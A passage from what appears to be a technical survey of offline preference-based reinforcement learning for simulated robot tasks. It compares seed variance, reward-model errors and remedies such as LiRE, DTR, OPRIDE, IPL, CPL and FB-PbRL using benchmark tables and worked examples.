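| **Average deviation** | P-IQL | 5.9 | 5.76 | 13.14 | 5.36 |
| | IPL | 4.2 | 7.22 | 3.98 | 4.5 |

IPL had a lower average deviation than P-IQL at three of the four sizes, but the gap is large only at 2,000 comparisons. Over the other three sizes, the deviation averages 5.7 for P-IQL and 5.3 for IPL.

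The jump at 2,000 comparisons comes mostly from two tasks. On plate sliding, P-IQL's success rate fell from 57% to 24% when the number of comparisons doubled, then recovered to 55% when it doubled again. The jump doesn't look like ordinary estimation error, which should be worst with 500 comparisons and shrink as more are added. Hejna and Sadigh drew the pairs at random and suggest that some sets of pairs were easier to learn from than others.

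The effect of the labels is also hard to isolate because the policies trained only on clips that appeared in the comparisons. A larger set of labels therefore gave IQL more clips to learn from as well as a better reward model. There were no runs with the true reward at each label-set size to separate these effects.

P-IQL's most consistent result in the table is on assembly with 2,000 comparisons, where it failed in every run and the deviation was zero.

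### Datasets on which the reward matters

Hopper and walker scores can hide errors in the reward model, so Choi and colleagues (2024) collected their own MetaWorld datasets. They ran eight tasks with six seeds each, using labels from a scripted teacher. Their results separate variation between seeds from variation between tasks much more clearly than hopper and walker scores do. The last row of the table gives the standard deviation of the eight task averages.

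| Task | True reward | P-IQL, 500 labels | P-IQL, 1,000 labels | IPL, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 88.3 ± 4.8 | 9.6 ± 5.7 | 9.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 13.9 |
| Press button past a wall | 56.3 ± 6.3 | 0.1 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 1.9 | 8.9 ± 9.8 |
| Close box | 93.4 ± 3.1 | 10.3 ± 8.2 | 17.1 ± 9.6 | 5.9 ± 5.8 |
| Turn dial | 75.4 ± 5.5 | 50.2 ± 8.5 | 59.1 ± 7.6 | 31.5 ± 12.5 |
| Sweep | 98.3 ± 1.9 | 79.8 ± 13.4 | 90.8 ± 9.7 | 27.2 ± 23.8 |
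| Sweep into hole | 78.8 ± 8.0 | 24.8 ± 5.3 | 26.1 ± 8.6 | 32.2 ± 7.4 |
| Open drawer | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 3.2 | 96.5 ± 4.0 | 19.0 ± 13.6 |
| Pull lever | 98.5 ± 1.8 | 50.5 ± 8.6 | 50.9 ± 10.9 | 31.2 ± 15.8 |
| **Average score** | 86.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 23.8 |
| **Average deviation** | 3.9 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| **Task spread** | 15.2 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 11.2 |

With 500 labels, P-IQL's success rate ranged from 0.13% to 98.07% across tasks. With the true reward, IQL's ranged from 56% to 100%. The learned reward lowered IQL's average success rate by 46 points and more than doubled the range across tasks, but it raised the average deviation across seeds by less than 3 points. Doubling the labels raised the average success rate by only 3 points.

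P-IQL and IPL are in the opposite order from 2023. IPL's average deviation was nearly twice P-IQL's, and IPL varied more on seven of the eight tasks.

One likely reason is that P-IQL in this study averaged three reward models, which cancels some of the differences between retrained models, whereas the 2023 baseline used only one. The recordings also differ. With 500 scripted labels, P-IQL opened the drawer in 66% of attempts in 2023 and 98% in 2024, while IPL fell from 62% to 19%. A gap that changes this much between two datasets for the same task is weak evidence about the methods in general.

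### How much of the deviation is test luck

Success rates vary by chance even when one finished policy repeats the same test. If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent episodes, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and 50 episodes, this is 7.1 percentage points.

Choi and colleagues averaged the last five saved policies from each run, giving 30 policies per task. Their figures imply that they tested each policy for 50 episodes and calculated the standard deviation across all 30 results. For example, P-IQL's success rate of 0.13 ± 0.50% on pressing a button past a wall matches two policies succeeding once each and the other 28 never succeeding. The published deviations therefore combine differences between seeds, differences between policies saved in the same run, and chance in the test episodes.

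Applying the formula to each task gives an average standard deviation from test luck alone of 3.8 points with the true reward, 4.6 for P-IQL and 5.7 for IPL. Subtracting the variance due to test luck from the total variance leaves a typical standard deviation of about 1 point with the true reward, 6 for P-IQL with 500 labels and 13 for IPL.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a learned reward makes IQL less consistent. With the true reward, the runs varied only slightly more than repeated tests of one policy would. With the learned reward they varied more, although more than half of P-IQL's remaining variance comes from the sweeping task. Part of the contrast arises because scores near 100% have little room to vary.

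The effect did not appear in a smaller experiment in the same study, for which Choi and colleagues made three datasets that included expert recordings. IQL with the true reward averaged 71.8% on these datasets, with an average deviation of 9.1. P-IQL with 500 labels averaged only 21.2%, but its deviation was no higher, at 7.7.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna et al., 2023) has a larger set of P-IQL results, covering six MetaWorld tasks in four conditions. The policies observed either the robot's state, with four seeds, or camera images, with three. The labels came from simulated regret. Across the 24 results, the average deviation was 3.6 for both P-IQL and the paper's own method, and 2.8 for fine-tuning a policy to imitate the preferred clips.

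Each run's score came from 200 test episodes. At P-IQL's success rates, chance variation in those episodes alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.1, so the reward model and IQL can account for little of the observed 3.6.

Results varied far more between tasks than between seeds, with P-IQL's success rate ranging from 16% to 84% across tasks. Much of that variation reflects differences in the recordings. The table compares the success rate in the recordings with P-IQL's success rate when it learned from 20,000 clips and observed the robot's state.

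| Task | Success in recordings | P-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Press button | 15.6% | 19.5% |
| Slide plate | 34.4% | 55.5% |
| Sweep into hole | 42.3% | 73.4% |
| Open door | 54.0% | 79.0% |
| Pick from bin | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| Open drawer | 60.1% | 76.2% |

The correlation between the columns is 0.94. Task spread therefore does not measure reward error either, unless the experimenter also has scores for the true reward on the same recordings. Choi and colleagues had those scores and used them to show that the extra spread in their experiments came from the learned reward.

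### Failing the same way every time

A simple model shows why an error in the reward can do great damage without adding seed variance. Let $T_j$ be IQL's average score on task $j$ with the true reward and $L_j$ the average number of points that the learned reward costs. A run with seed $i$ then scores

$$S_{ij} = T_j - L_j + u_{ij}$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the run's departure from the average. Seed variance depends only on $u_{ij}$, and task spread depends on $T_j - L_j$. If every retrained reward model makes the same mistake, the whole effect goes into $L_j$. In Choi and colleagues' results with 500 labels, $L_j$ ranges from 2 points for opening the drawer to 83 for closing the box. The deviations for those tasks are 3 and 8.

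Consistent failure across seeds doesn't prove misspecification. Underfitting can also affect every seed in the same way, because every run stops training at the same point. In box closing, P-IQL's success rate rose from 10% to 32% when Choi and colleagues trained the reward model for longer, so underfitting caused part of the failure, as it did in button pressing.

Seed variance can rise when the reward model improves. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with an average of $m$ can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$, which is about 4 for an average of 0.13 and 50 for an average of 50. A method that always fails will therefore have similar scores across seeds, and those scores may vary more once it starts to succeed.

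Training the reward model for longer raised both P-IQL's average score and its variation between seeds. For pressing a button past a wall, the success rate rose from 0.1% to 25.4% and the deviation between seeds rose from 0.5 to 10.3. Over all eight tasks, the average score rose from 40.4 to 56.7 and the average deviation between seeds rose from 6.7 to 8.5, while the spread between tasks fell from 35.4 to 29.4. An experimenter who chose the reward model with the lowest seed variance would therefore have kept the one with the lower average score.

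### Low scores with small deviations in 2026

In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested several preference-based methods on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks where a perfect episode earns 1,000 points. The recordings came from an agent that explored for novelty with no task, so they contained little good behaviour. Each method received 2,000 scripted comparisons and ran with five seeds.

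OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE all fit a reward model and then train IQL on it, and each adds something to plain P-IQL. CLARIFY looks for pairs that are easy to tell apart, and LiRE, the method of Choi and colleagues, builds ranked lists of clips. The other two methods in the table, DPPO and OPPO, have no reward model. The table shows the returns of all five methods on the walker tasks.

| Task | OPRL | CLARIFY | LiRE | DPPO | OPPO |
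|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 437 ± 7 | 423 ± 6 | 395 ± 2 | 403 ± 11 | 413 ± 7 |
| Walk | 215 ± 3 | 214 ± 4 | 199 ± 3 | 218 ± 10 | 220 ± 4 |
| Run | 96 ± 2 | 95 ± 2 | 89 ± 1 | 92 ± 3 | 94 ± 1 |
| Flip | 267 ± 6 | 263 ± 3 | 248 ± 2 | 256 ± 11 | 263 ± 5 |

Every IQL-based score is low, with deviations across seeds of at most 7 points on a 1,000-point scale. These deviations are among the smallest in this literature, but they don't show that the methods learn well from the data. Using the same recordings, Yang and colleagues' own method, which first learns a general representation of the environment and then adapts it to the comparisons, averaged 763 on the four tasks.

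Poor recordings, rather than the reward models, may explain why all five methods in the table scored low. DPPO and OPPO don't fit a reward, and they scored about as low as the IQL-based methods.

Another experiment in the paper also suggests that the reward model was not the cause of IQL's low scores. Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to 2,000 comparisons and used it to fine-tune their pre-trained learner. The fine-tuned learner averaged 601 on the walker tasks, more than twice what any IQL-based method achieved. The comparison isn't exact because the reward networks were not identical. Running IQL with the true reward on the same recordings would have settled the question, but the study didn't include this test.

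OPRL's deviations also varied widely between tasks, even with the same learner. They averaged 4 points on the walker and 66 in the four-room maze. With the goal in the maze's top-right room, OPRL scored 400 ± 126.

Human labels produced another consistent failure in a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of these labels contradicted the true reward. On the recordings of human demonstrations, LiRE scored 4.5 ± 1.8, against 76.3 ± 14.4 for DPPO. A reward model that fits such labels well will tend to favour the wrong clips, whichever seed it starts from. Yang and colleagues give a different reason, which would also affect every run. They say LiRE needs the same clips to recur in many comparisons, and these labels don't provide that.

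### Reporting choices that change the numbers

Different papers measure P-IQL at different points in training. Hejna and Sadigh reported the final score for the human-labelled datasets. For their MetaWorld table, they averaged the five seeds at each checkpoint and reported the highest average. *Contrastive Preference Learning* also reported a peak, after smoothing each curve over eight checkpoints. Choi and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints.

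Reporting the best checkpoint's score inflates the result even if the policy never improves. Suppose a method's true success rate stays at 60% and each checkpoint gets 20 test episodes for each of five seeds. The average across seeds then has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the best of 20 checkpoints will score around 69%. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each seed would inflate the result further, and Hejna and colleagues rejected that practice as too optimistic.

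Reporting the peak also hides a collapse later in training, which results from the last five checkpoints would show. IPL often does best before training ends, so the choice between these measures may have contributed to its good MetaWorld results in 2023 and its poor ones in 2024. In a real application without a true reward, the only way to find the peak is to test many policies on people or hardware.

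Scripted labels remove another source of variation, the inconsistency of human raters. Choi and colleagues ran one test with 200 labels from a member of their team, on a new button-pressing dataset. P-IQL succeeded in 38.0 ± 8.9% of attempts with the usual preference formula and 43.3 ± 25.7% with their own. The averages are close, but the deviation was nearly three times as large with their formula. One task and one rater are too few to say whether human labels usually have this effect.

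Tuning may matter most. Hejna and colleagues tuned P-IQL's reward model for 10,000 comparisons and kept the same number of training steps when they increased the comparisons per clip. On a door-opening task, the reward model's final loss was near zero with two comparisons per clip but near 0.16 with sixteen, and P-IQL's success rate sometimes fell as the labels increased. They attribute this to underfitting, because the reward model stopped training too soon. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that P-IQL responds erratically to more data.

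## Reducing the damage: better reward models, pessimism and methods without a reward model

An experimenter can collect more informative labels, make the policy learner more cautious about the predicted rewards, or train without a separate reward model. Researchers test these remedies with ablations, in which they remove or replace one component and rerun the method. If a new reward model restores performance on a task while IQL and the recordings stay the same, the old reward model caused the damage.

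### Ranked lists of clips

In a standard preference dataset, raters compare most clips with only one other clip, so the data contain little information about how much better one clip is than another. Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE), which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2024, also asks raters to compare two clips at a time, but it arranges the clips in ranked lists.

To place a new clip, the rater compares it with the one in the middle of the list. If the new clip is better, the rater next compares it with the middle of the upper half, and so on until it has a position or ties with another clip. In a list of seven clips this takes at most three comparisons, and the new clip's position implies how it compares with all seven.

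LiRE starts a new list after every 100 labels. In the experiments, each label yielded 11.3 training pairs on average, so with 500 labels the reward model trained on about 5,700 pairs but only 240 clips, instead of 500 pairs from 1,000 clips. A clip near the top of a list is preferred to nearly all the others in it, so training raises its score more often than that of a clip in the middle.

LiRE also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with the linear one described earlier, in which the odds of preferring a clip equal the ratio of the two partial returns. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula fits three clips with partial returns of 0, 1 and 2. The linear formula gives the same odds only if the returns are in the proportions 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which makes the gap between the best two clips almost three times the gap between the worst two. This counteracts the tendency of reward models to give very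 good and fairly good steps similar scores.

The table shows the effect of each change on IQL's success rate in percent, with 500 labels from a scripted teacher.

| Task | Bradley–Terry, separate pairs | Bradley–Terry, lists | Linear, separate pairs | Linear, lists | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close box | 10.3 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 51.5 | 93.4 |
| Turn dial | 50.2 | 65.9 | 77.3 | 79.1 | 75.4 |
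| Pull lever | 50.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 | 95.7 | 98.5 |

Both changes helped, and on the box-closing task most of the gain appeared only when they were combined. Longer lists also helped. With the linear formula, success on the button-pressing task rose from 36.9% with separate pairs to 67.2% with lists of 100 labels and 77.7% with a single list of 500, although the longer lists contain fewer clips.

Choi and colleagues plotted predicted against true rewards for the clips in the box-closing task. The predictions correlated more strongly with the true rewards when the model had trained on lists, and the linear formula widened the differences among the best clips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the wider differences help the policy learner tell optimal from merely decent behaviour, but the plots alone cannot establish that.

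A shortage of labels was not the only reason P-IQL failed on the same tasks. With the Bradley–Terry formula and separate pairs, it stayed below 50% success on three of them even with 2,000 labels. IQL and the recordings were also adequate, since in the task of pressing a button past a wall, LiRE raised success from 0.1% to 79.1% with 500 labels, which is higher than the 56.3% that IQL achieved with the true reward.

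The experimenters also modelled the rater's values correctly, because the scripted teacher compared clips by partial return, as the reward model assumed. However, the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters make random mistakes, and this teacher made none. The labels therefore gave the model little information about the size of reward differences, and the ranked lists supply that information.

### When the ranking is wrong

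Using a list means assuming that preferences are transitive, so that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The rater in the earlier hopper example broke this rule by preferring C to A. Suppose a list already ranks A above B, and this rater compares C with B and prefers B. C then goes to the bottom, and the dataset records A as better than C, although the rater would have said the opposite if asked to compare them. The data LiRE produces therefore doesn't show the rater's inconsistency, which makes a low training loss even weaker evidence that the preference model is right.

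When Choi and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the answers, LiRE's performance fell less than that of the linear model trained on separate pairs, even though an early mistake can send a clip to the wrong half of LiRE's list and create many wrong pairs. On lever pulling, LiRE with 30% of the answers reversed still did better than the other model with clean labels. The test covered only random reversals, which are as likely to move a clip up the list as down. A rater who consistently overrates one kind of movement would move all such clips up.

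LiRE also depends on raters who can see small differences. When the scripted teacher labeled more pairs as ties, the score on the button-pressing task fell to about the level of the linear model without lists.

With this method, IQL does not always match its performance under the true reward. On a simulated humanoid walking task, the method raised the return from 84 to 104, while IQL with the true reward reached 251. Yang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on recordings of an agent exploring without a task. LiRE was the best IQL-based method on Cheetah, a two-legged runner, with an average return of 313. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, it averaged 379, while OPRL, which could choose its own comparisons, averaged 631.

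### Combining reward models and keeping to recorded trajectories

Other remedies assume that the predicted rewards will contain errors and are designed to limit how much those errors affect the policy. In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization (DTR), which Tu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to prevent bad trajectory stitching, does this in two ways.

Tu and colleagues' method begins with ensemble normalisation, which rescales each reward model's outputs to run from 0 to 1 before averaging them. Suppose one model gives three steps rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Without rescaling, the averages are 0.35, 0.66 and 0.51, and the second model determines their order almost alone because its outputs vary more. With rescaling, the averages are 0, 0.75 and 0.75. The last two steps now tie because the models disagree about which is better.

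DTR then trains a Decision Transformer with a loss that combines imitation with Q-values:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} - \frac{\eta}{\mathbb{E}|Q|}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\hat a)\big]$$

Here $\hat a$ is the action that the policy proposes. The imitation term teaches the policy which recorded actions had a high predicted return over the rest of the trajectory. The Q term favors actions with high estimated values, including combinations that no recording contains. The weight $\eta$ starts at zero and rises steadily, so the policy learns the good recorded trajectories before it tries to improve on them. When the trained policy acts, it proposes an action for each of five target returns and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

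With rewards learned from human labels, DTR averaged 82.9 on the nine datasets of running robots, compared with 73.3 for P-IQL. Keeping $\eta$ constant lowered DTR's average to 79.6, and leaving out ensemble normalisation lowered it to 80.3, so neither component accounts for most of the gain over P-IQL. An earlier method that also combined a sequence model with Q-learning reached 78.3 on the same kind of learned reward, so combining the two probably matters more than the details DTR adds.

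When Tu and colleagues applied the same normalisation to the true rewards, performance dropped significantly. The normalisation therefore seems to correct a fault specific to the learned rewards, which in their data differed very little from step to step.

The loss formula suggests one reason why normalisation helps. If every reward lies near 0.5, that shared constant makes $\mathbb{E}|Q|$ large and shrinks the influence of the differences between rewards. Normalisation removes most of the constant. A larger scale cannot explain the benefit, because doubling all rewards doubles both $Q$ and $\mathbb{E}|Q|$ and changes nothing.

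### How strongly to restrict the policy

IQL already restricts its policy by imitating recorded actions, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how far it can move away from them. If $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the share of an action in the recordings, the ideal result of weighted imitation is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose an action makes up 1% of the recordings in some state and is no better than the others, but the learned reward makes its advantage 1 too high. The policy then chooses it 17% of the time at $\beta = 3$ and 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$. An action that never occurs in the recordings has zero probability at any $\beta$, at least before the policy network generalises.

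The restriction applies equally to good actions. If the rare action really is better by 1, the policy at $\beta = 1$ still chooses it only 2.7% of the time. Tu and colleagues' results show that both too much and too little caution can hurt performance. With learned rewards, DTR did better on the running tasks than both a Decision Transformer without Q-values and TD3+BC, which is freer to depart from the recorded data.

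Lowering $\beta$ is the easiest of these remedies to test, since it requires no new labels or reward model. If the score rises, the learned advantages were probably too unreliable or too large for the original setting. A lower $\beta$ cannot help where the recorded behaviour is poor.

### Discounting uncertain futures more heavily

*OPRIDE* (2026) makes the learner more cautious only at the steps where its value estimates differ most. It trains several reward models, fits value functions to each, and measures the variance of their Q-values at every recorded step. For the steps with the largest variance in each training batch, it replaces the usual discount factor with a smaller one. Reduced factors between 0.7 and 0.8 worked well.

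Suppose a short hop and a long leap both lead to states worth 60, but the learned reward makes the state after the leap look worth 70. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no immediate reward, the hop has a Q-value of 59.4 and the leap 69.3. If the value functions' estimates for the leap differ and the leap's discount factor drops to 0.8, its Q-value falls to 56, and the learner chooses the hop.

Lowering the discount factor for uncertain actions is cautious only if future values are positive. *OPRIDE* assumes rewards between 0 and 1, which guarantees that. Suppose the experimenter has shifted the rewards so that the two states appear to be worth −60 and −50. The hop's Q-value is then −59.4 and the leap's is −49.5. Lowering the leap's discount factor to 0.8 raises its Q-value to −40, so the uncertain action looks even better. An experimenter who copies the method therefore has to check the zero point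 of the rewards first.

The same work selects comparisons with the help of the value functions. For two value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, it looks for the pair of clips that maximises

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\sigma^1)-V_j(\sigma^1)\big)-\big(V_i(\sigma^0)-V_j(\sigma^0)\big)\Big|$$

The first clip's value then exceeds the second's by much more under one value function than under the other. OPRL instead chooses pairs of clips on which reward models disagree, so it can use labels on steps that no good policy would reach.

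An ablation on seven robot-arm tasks separates the effects of the two ideas. Each method received only ten comparisons per task. Averaged over the tasks, the Preference Transformer baseline scored 45.8. With random comparisons, the variable discount scored 58.1 and an earlier form of pessimism about learned rewards scored 46.6. Adding the value-based choice of comparisons to the variable discount raised the average to 83.5, while choosing them by disagreement between reward models gave 56.8.

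Better-chosen labels thus added about twice as much as the discount did. With so few labels, estimation error is bound to be large. Choosing comparisons well reduces that error directly, while the discount only makes the learner less sensitive to the error that remains.

*OPRIDE* also includes the control runs with zero, random and reversed rewards. On a sweeping task, the full method scored 78.5 and the best control scored 29.0. But on a pushing task, the full method scored 59.1 and the zero-reward control scored 57.5, so the learned reward contributed almost nothing.

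### Pessimism over all plausible rewards

Variance between a few networks is a rough guide to uncertainty, because networks trained on the same labels can make the same error. A more principled approach is to take all the reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well and optimise the policy's return under the least favourable one.

Suppose two reward functions fit the labels about equally well. A policy of short hops earns 5 under both, and a policy of long leaps earns 2 under one and 10 under the other. Averaging the two rewards gives the leaps 6, so a learner that maximizes the average chooses them. A pessimistic learner compares the policies by their worst cases, 2 for the leaps and 5 for the hops, and chooses the hops.

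In 2026, Ren and Xie proved a guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm that learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. It repeats two steps:

1. For the current policy, it searches for a reward function and a value function that fit the labels and the Bellman equation while making the policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded behaviour.
2. It changes the policy to favour the actions to which that value function gives high values.

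At the end, it keeps all the policies from these rounds and picks one at random for each episode. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy available and $\bar\pi$ the result, the loss in return is at most of the order

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\bar\pi)\;\approx\;H^2\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the preference model, provided the algorithm runs for enough rounds. As before, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of comparisons and $C$ the measure of coverage.

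$C$ refers only to $\pi^*$, so the recordings must cover the states and actions that the best policy uses, but they need not cover those that a misled policy might use. The earlier bound for a learner without pessimism required coverage of both, because a single rare, overrated action could ruin the result. Here, if the labels don't determine the reward for that action, the algorithm can consider a low reward for it, which removes the incentive to choose it.

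Pessimism does not help if the true reward is missing from the set of plausible ones, because the algorithm then optimizes for the worst case among wrong rewards. Ren and Xie assume that the reward class contains the true reward, that the value functions can represent the results of Bellman updates, and that raters follow a Bradley–Terry model based on partial return. The first assumption fails if the reward model lacks a necessary input, and the last fails if raters judge by regret.

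The theorem also requires far more comparisons than the few hundred or few thousand used in the benchmarks. For trajectories of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, getting within 10 points of the best return requires on the order of a million comparisons, even with perfect coverage and ignoring constants. The theorem shows which kind of coverage a pessimistic method needs, but it does not predict how well such a method will perform with 500 labels.

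Practical methods follow this scheme only loosely. Tu and colleagues analyse an algorithm that uses the least favourable plausible reward, but their practical method, DTR, trains on the average of several normalised reward models.

### Inverse Preference Learning: reading the reward off Q

If errors pass from the reward model into Q, one might fit Q to the labels directly. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), introduced by Hejna and Sadigh in 2023, does so with the rearranged Bellman equation, which gives the reward that Q and V imply at every recorded step:

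$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

IPL puts this implied reward in the place of $\hat r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_Q[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r_Q(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t r_Q(s^0_t,a^0_t)\Big)$$

Training alternates between updating Q and updating V. The Q update minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus the penalty $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r_Q^2]$. The penalty fixes the constant that the labels do not determine. The V update moves V towards the Q-values of the better recorded actions, as in IQL. The policy again comes from weighted imitation.

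The cross-entropy loss can use only the labelled pairs, but the penalty covers both the labelled pairs and the unlabelled recordings. On the unlabelled recordings it has a simple interpretation. Written out, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

when each step has one recorded successor. This is IQL's own loss for Q with a reward of zero. IPL therefore treats unlabelled steps as worth nothing unless what the network has learned from the labelled ones suggests otherwise. That is a mild form of caution if good behaviour has a positive reward, and the opposite if most rewards should be negative.

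Hejna and Sadigh proved that IPL converges to the optimal policy for the reward function that best fits the preferences under the penalty in IPL's loss. The proof assumes that the underlying learner can find optimal policies and that the penalised loss has a single minimum. A separate reward model trained with the same penalty would have the same target. IPL therefore removes the reward network but keeps the preference model, so it is still misspecified if raters judge by regret or the inputs leave out something they care about.

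The method also introduces a moving target, because the implied reward depends on value estimates that change during training. Suppose $Q = 10$ for some step, the next state's value is 9 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The implied reward is 1.09. If the next update raises that value to 9.5, the implied reward drops to about 0.6 although no label has changed, and training has to correct Q again. This sometimes makes training unstable, which Hejna and Sadigh call a core limitation.

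In their ablations, the hopper score collapsed without the penalty, and other design choices seemed to matter much less. Training on whole clips instead of shorter windows lowered the score from 73.6 to 70.5 on the hopper and from 57.6 to 53.2 on the can-moving task. Replacing IQL's rule for V with the one from XQL, another offline learner, raised the hopper score to 80.4 and lowered the walker score from 59.9 to 57.8.

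Removing the separate reward network, as IPL does, did not consistently improve on P-IQL. IPL scored close to P-IQL on the human-labelled datasets and well below it on the tasks that Choi and colleagues designed to make the reward matter, so the reward network was probably not the main source of P-IQL's errors. IPL still has a practical advantage, because the experimenter doesn't have to choose a reward network or decide when to stop training it, which removes one opportunity for underfitting.

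### Contrastive Preference Learning: scoring clips by the policy's probabilities

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), published by Hejna and colleagues in 2023, removes the value functions as well. It starts from the regret model, in which raters compare clips by the sum of their optimal advantages, and uses a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In that framework the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight of $\alpha$, so the best policy gives every action some probability:

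$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\big(A^*(s,a)/\alpha\big)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

The advantage of an action is thus its log-probability under the best policy, multiplied by $\alpha$. Substituting this into the regret model gives a prediction that contains only the policy:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^0]=\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a^1_t\mid s^1_t)-\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a^0_t\mid s^0_t)\Big)$$

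Training adjusts $\pi$ until these predictions match the labels. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in one clip probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, and gives the two in another clip 0.4 and 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the clips score $\log 0.72$ and $\log 0.20$, and the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip is 0.72 / 0.92 = 78%. If the rater prefers it, training makes its actions more likely and the second clip's actions less likely.

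The arbitrary constant that causes problems for P-IQL cannot appear, because adding a constant to every advantage would make the action probabilities in a state sum to something other than 1. There are also no Bellman updates, so an error at one step does not spread backwards through Q. However, this means that training cannot use Bellman updates to compute the consequences of a recorded action, so the labels must already contain that information.

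Hejna and colleagues proved that CPL recovers the optimal policy when it has unlimited labels based on regret. Labels based on partial return can mislead CPL. In the corridor task, one clip might show the robot stepping into the goal, and another might show it taking a correct step far from the goal. Both actions are optimal, so a rater who goes by regret has no preference. A rater who goes by partial return always picks the first clip because it contains the reward. CPL can fit these labels by making the correct step far from the goal less likely, even though that step is optimal. P-IQL would interpret the same labels correctly.

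Limited data creates another problem. Halving all four probabilities in the example above reduces the products to 0.18 and 0.05 but leaves the prediction at 78%. The labels therefore cannot prevent the policy from giving half of its probability to actions that no recording contains. Hejna and colleagues point out this weakness and offer versions with conservative regularisers. They also train the policy to imitate the recordings before using any preferences.

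CPL ran 1.6 times as fast as the reinforcement-learning baselines and used a quarter as many parameters. It beat them on five of six robot-arm tasks when the dataset contained many comparisons per clip. The labels came from simulated regret, which CPL was designed for. On the walker dataset labelled by a human who followed fixed rules, CPL did considerably worse than P-IQL.

### Forward-backward representations

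Both of these methods learn about the task and the environment at the same time, from scratch. FB-PbRL (Yang and colleagues, 2026) learns about them separately. It first uses reward-free recordings to learn where actions lead, and then uses the preferences only to decide which outcomes are worth reaching.

The starting point is the successor measure $M(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted number of future visits to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up gives Q. The method approximates the successor measure by the product of a forward network $F$ and a backward network $B$, each of which outputs a vector:

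$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')\,r(s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top\underbrace{\sum_{s'}B(s')\,r(s')}_{z}$$

In practice, an average over the recordings replaces the last sum. The policy depends on the reward only through the vector $z$, which typically has a few hundred entries. Once $F$ and $B$ are trained, switching to a new task only requires changing $z$.

With preferences, nobody knows the rewards from which to calculate $z$, so the method searches for it. It represents each clip by the average of $B$ over its steps, $z_\sigma$, and minimises

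$$-\log\,\mathrm{logistic}\big(z^\top(z_{\sigma^+}-z_{\sigma^-})\big)$$

where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred clip. This moves $z$ towards the preferred clips and away from the rejected ones. With $B$ fixed, the loss is convex, meaning that the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A second stage adjusts $F$, $B$ and the policy along with $z$.

This loss still contains a reward function. The derivation assumes that the reward is a linear function of $B$, and under the method's other conditions the reward for state $s$ is $B(s)^\top z$. The loss is then the Bradley–Terry loss with each clip's average reward in place of its sum. Unlike a separate neural network trained on a few thousand labels, this method can learn only rewards that are linear combinations of features that already describe how the environment behaves.

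To test whether this matters, Yang and colleagues built a version that uses the same representations but takes its rewards from a conventional Bradley–Terry reward network. The table shows average returns over four tasks for each robot, alongside those of the best IQL-based method. A perfect episode scores 1,000.

| Robot | Best IQL-based method | Representations with a Bradley–Terry reward network | FB-PbRL |
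|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313.4 | 536.6 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 600.6 | 794.5 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 714.1 | 846.9 |

Removing the reward network added 85 to 194 points. On Cheetah and Walker, however, most of the improvement over IQL came from the pre-trained representations and their policy learner. This is further evidence that poor rewards were only one of the problems with these recordings.

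The two versions in the ablation also differed in more than the reward network, since the version with one followed a different training schedule and used an extra loss for Q. The ablation reports 794.5 on Walker, but the main results for the same method imply 762.9, which would reduce the gain from 194 to 162 points. Adjusting the representations was also important. When Yang and colleagues searched only for $z$ and left the networks fixed, the averages were 533 on Walker and 663 on Quadruped, below those of the version with a reward network.

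FB-PbRL needs few labels once it has good representations. On Quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. Performance also declined only gradually as the share of randomly corrupted labels rose to 20%. As that share approached 50%, performance dropped and the method's lead over the others shrank.

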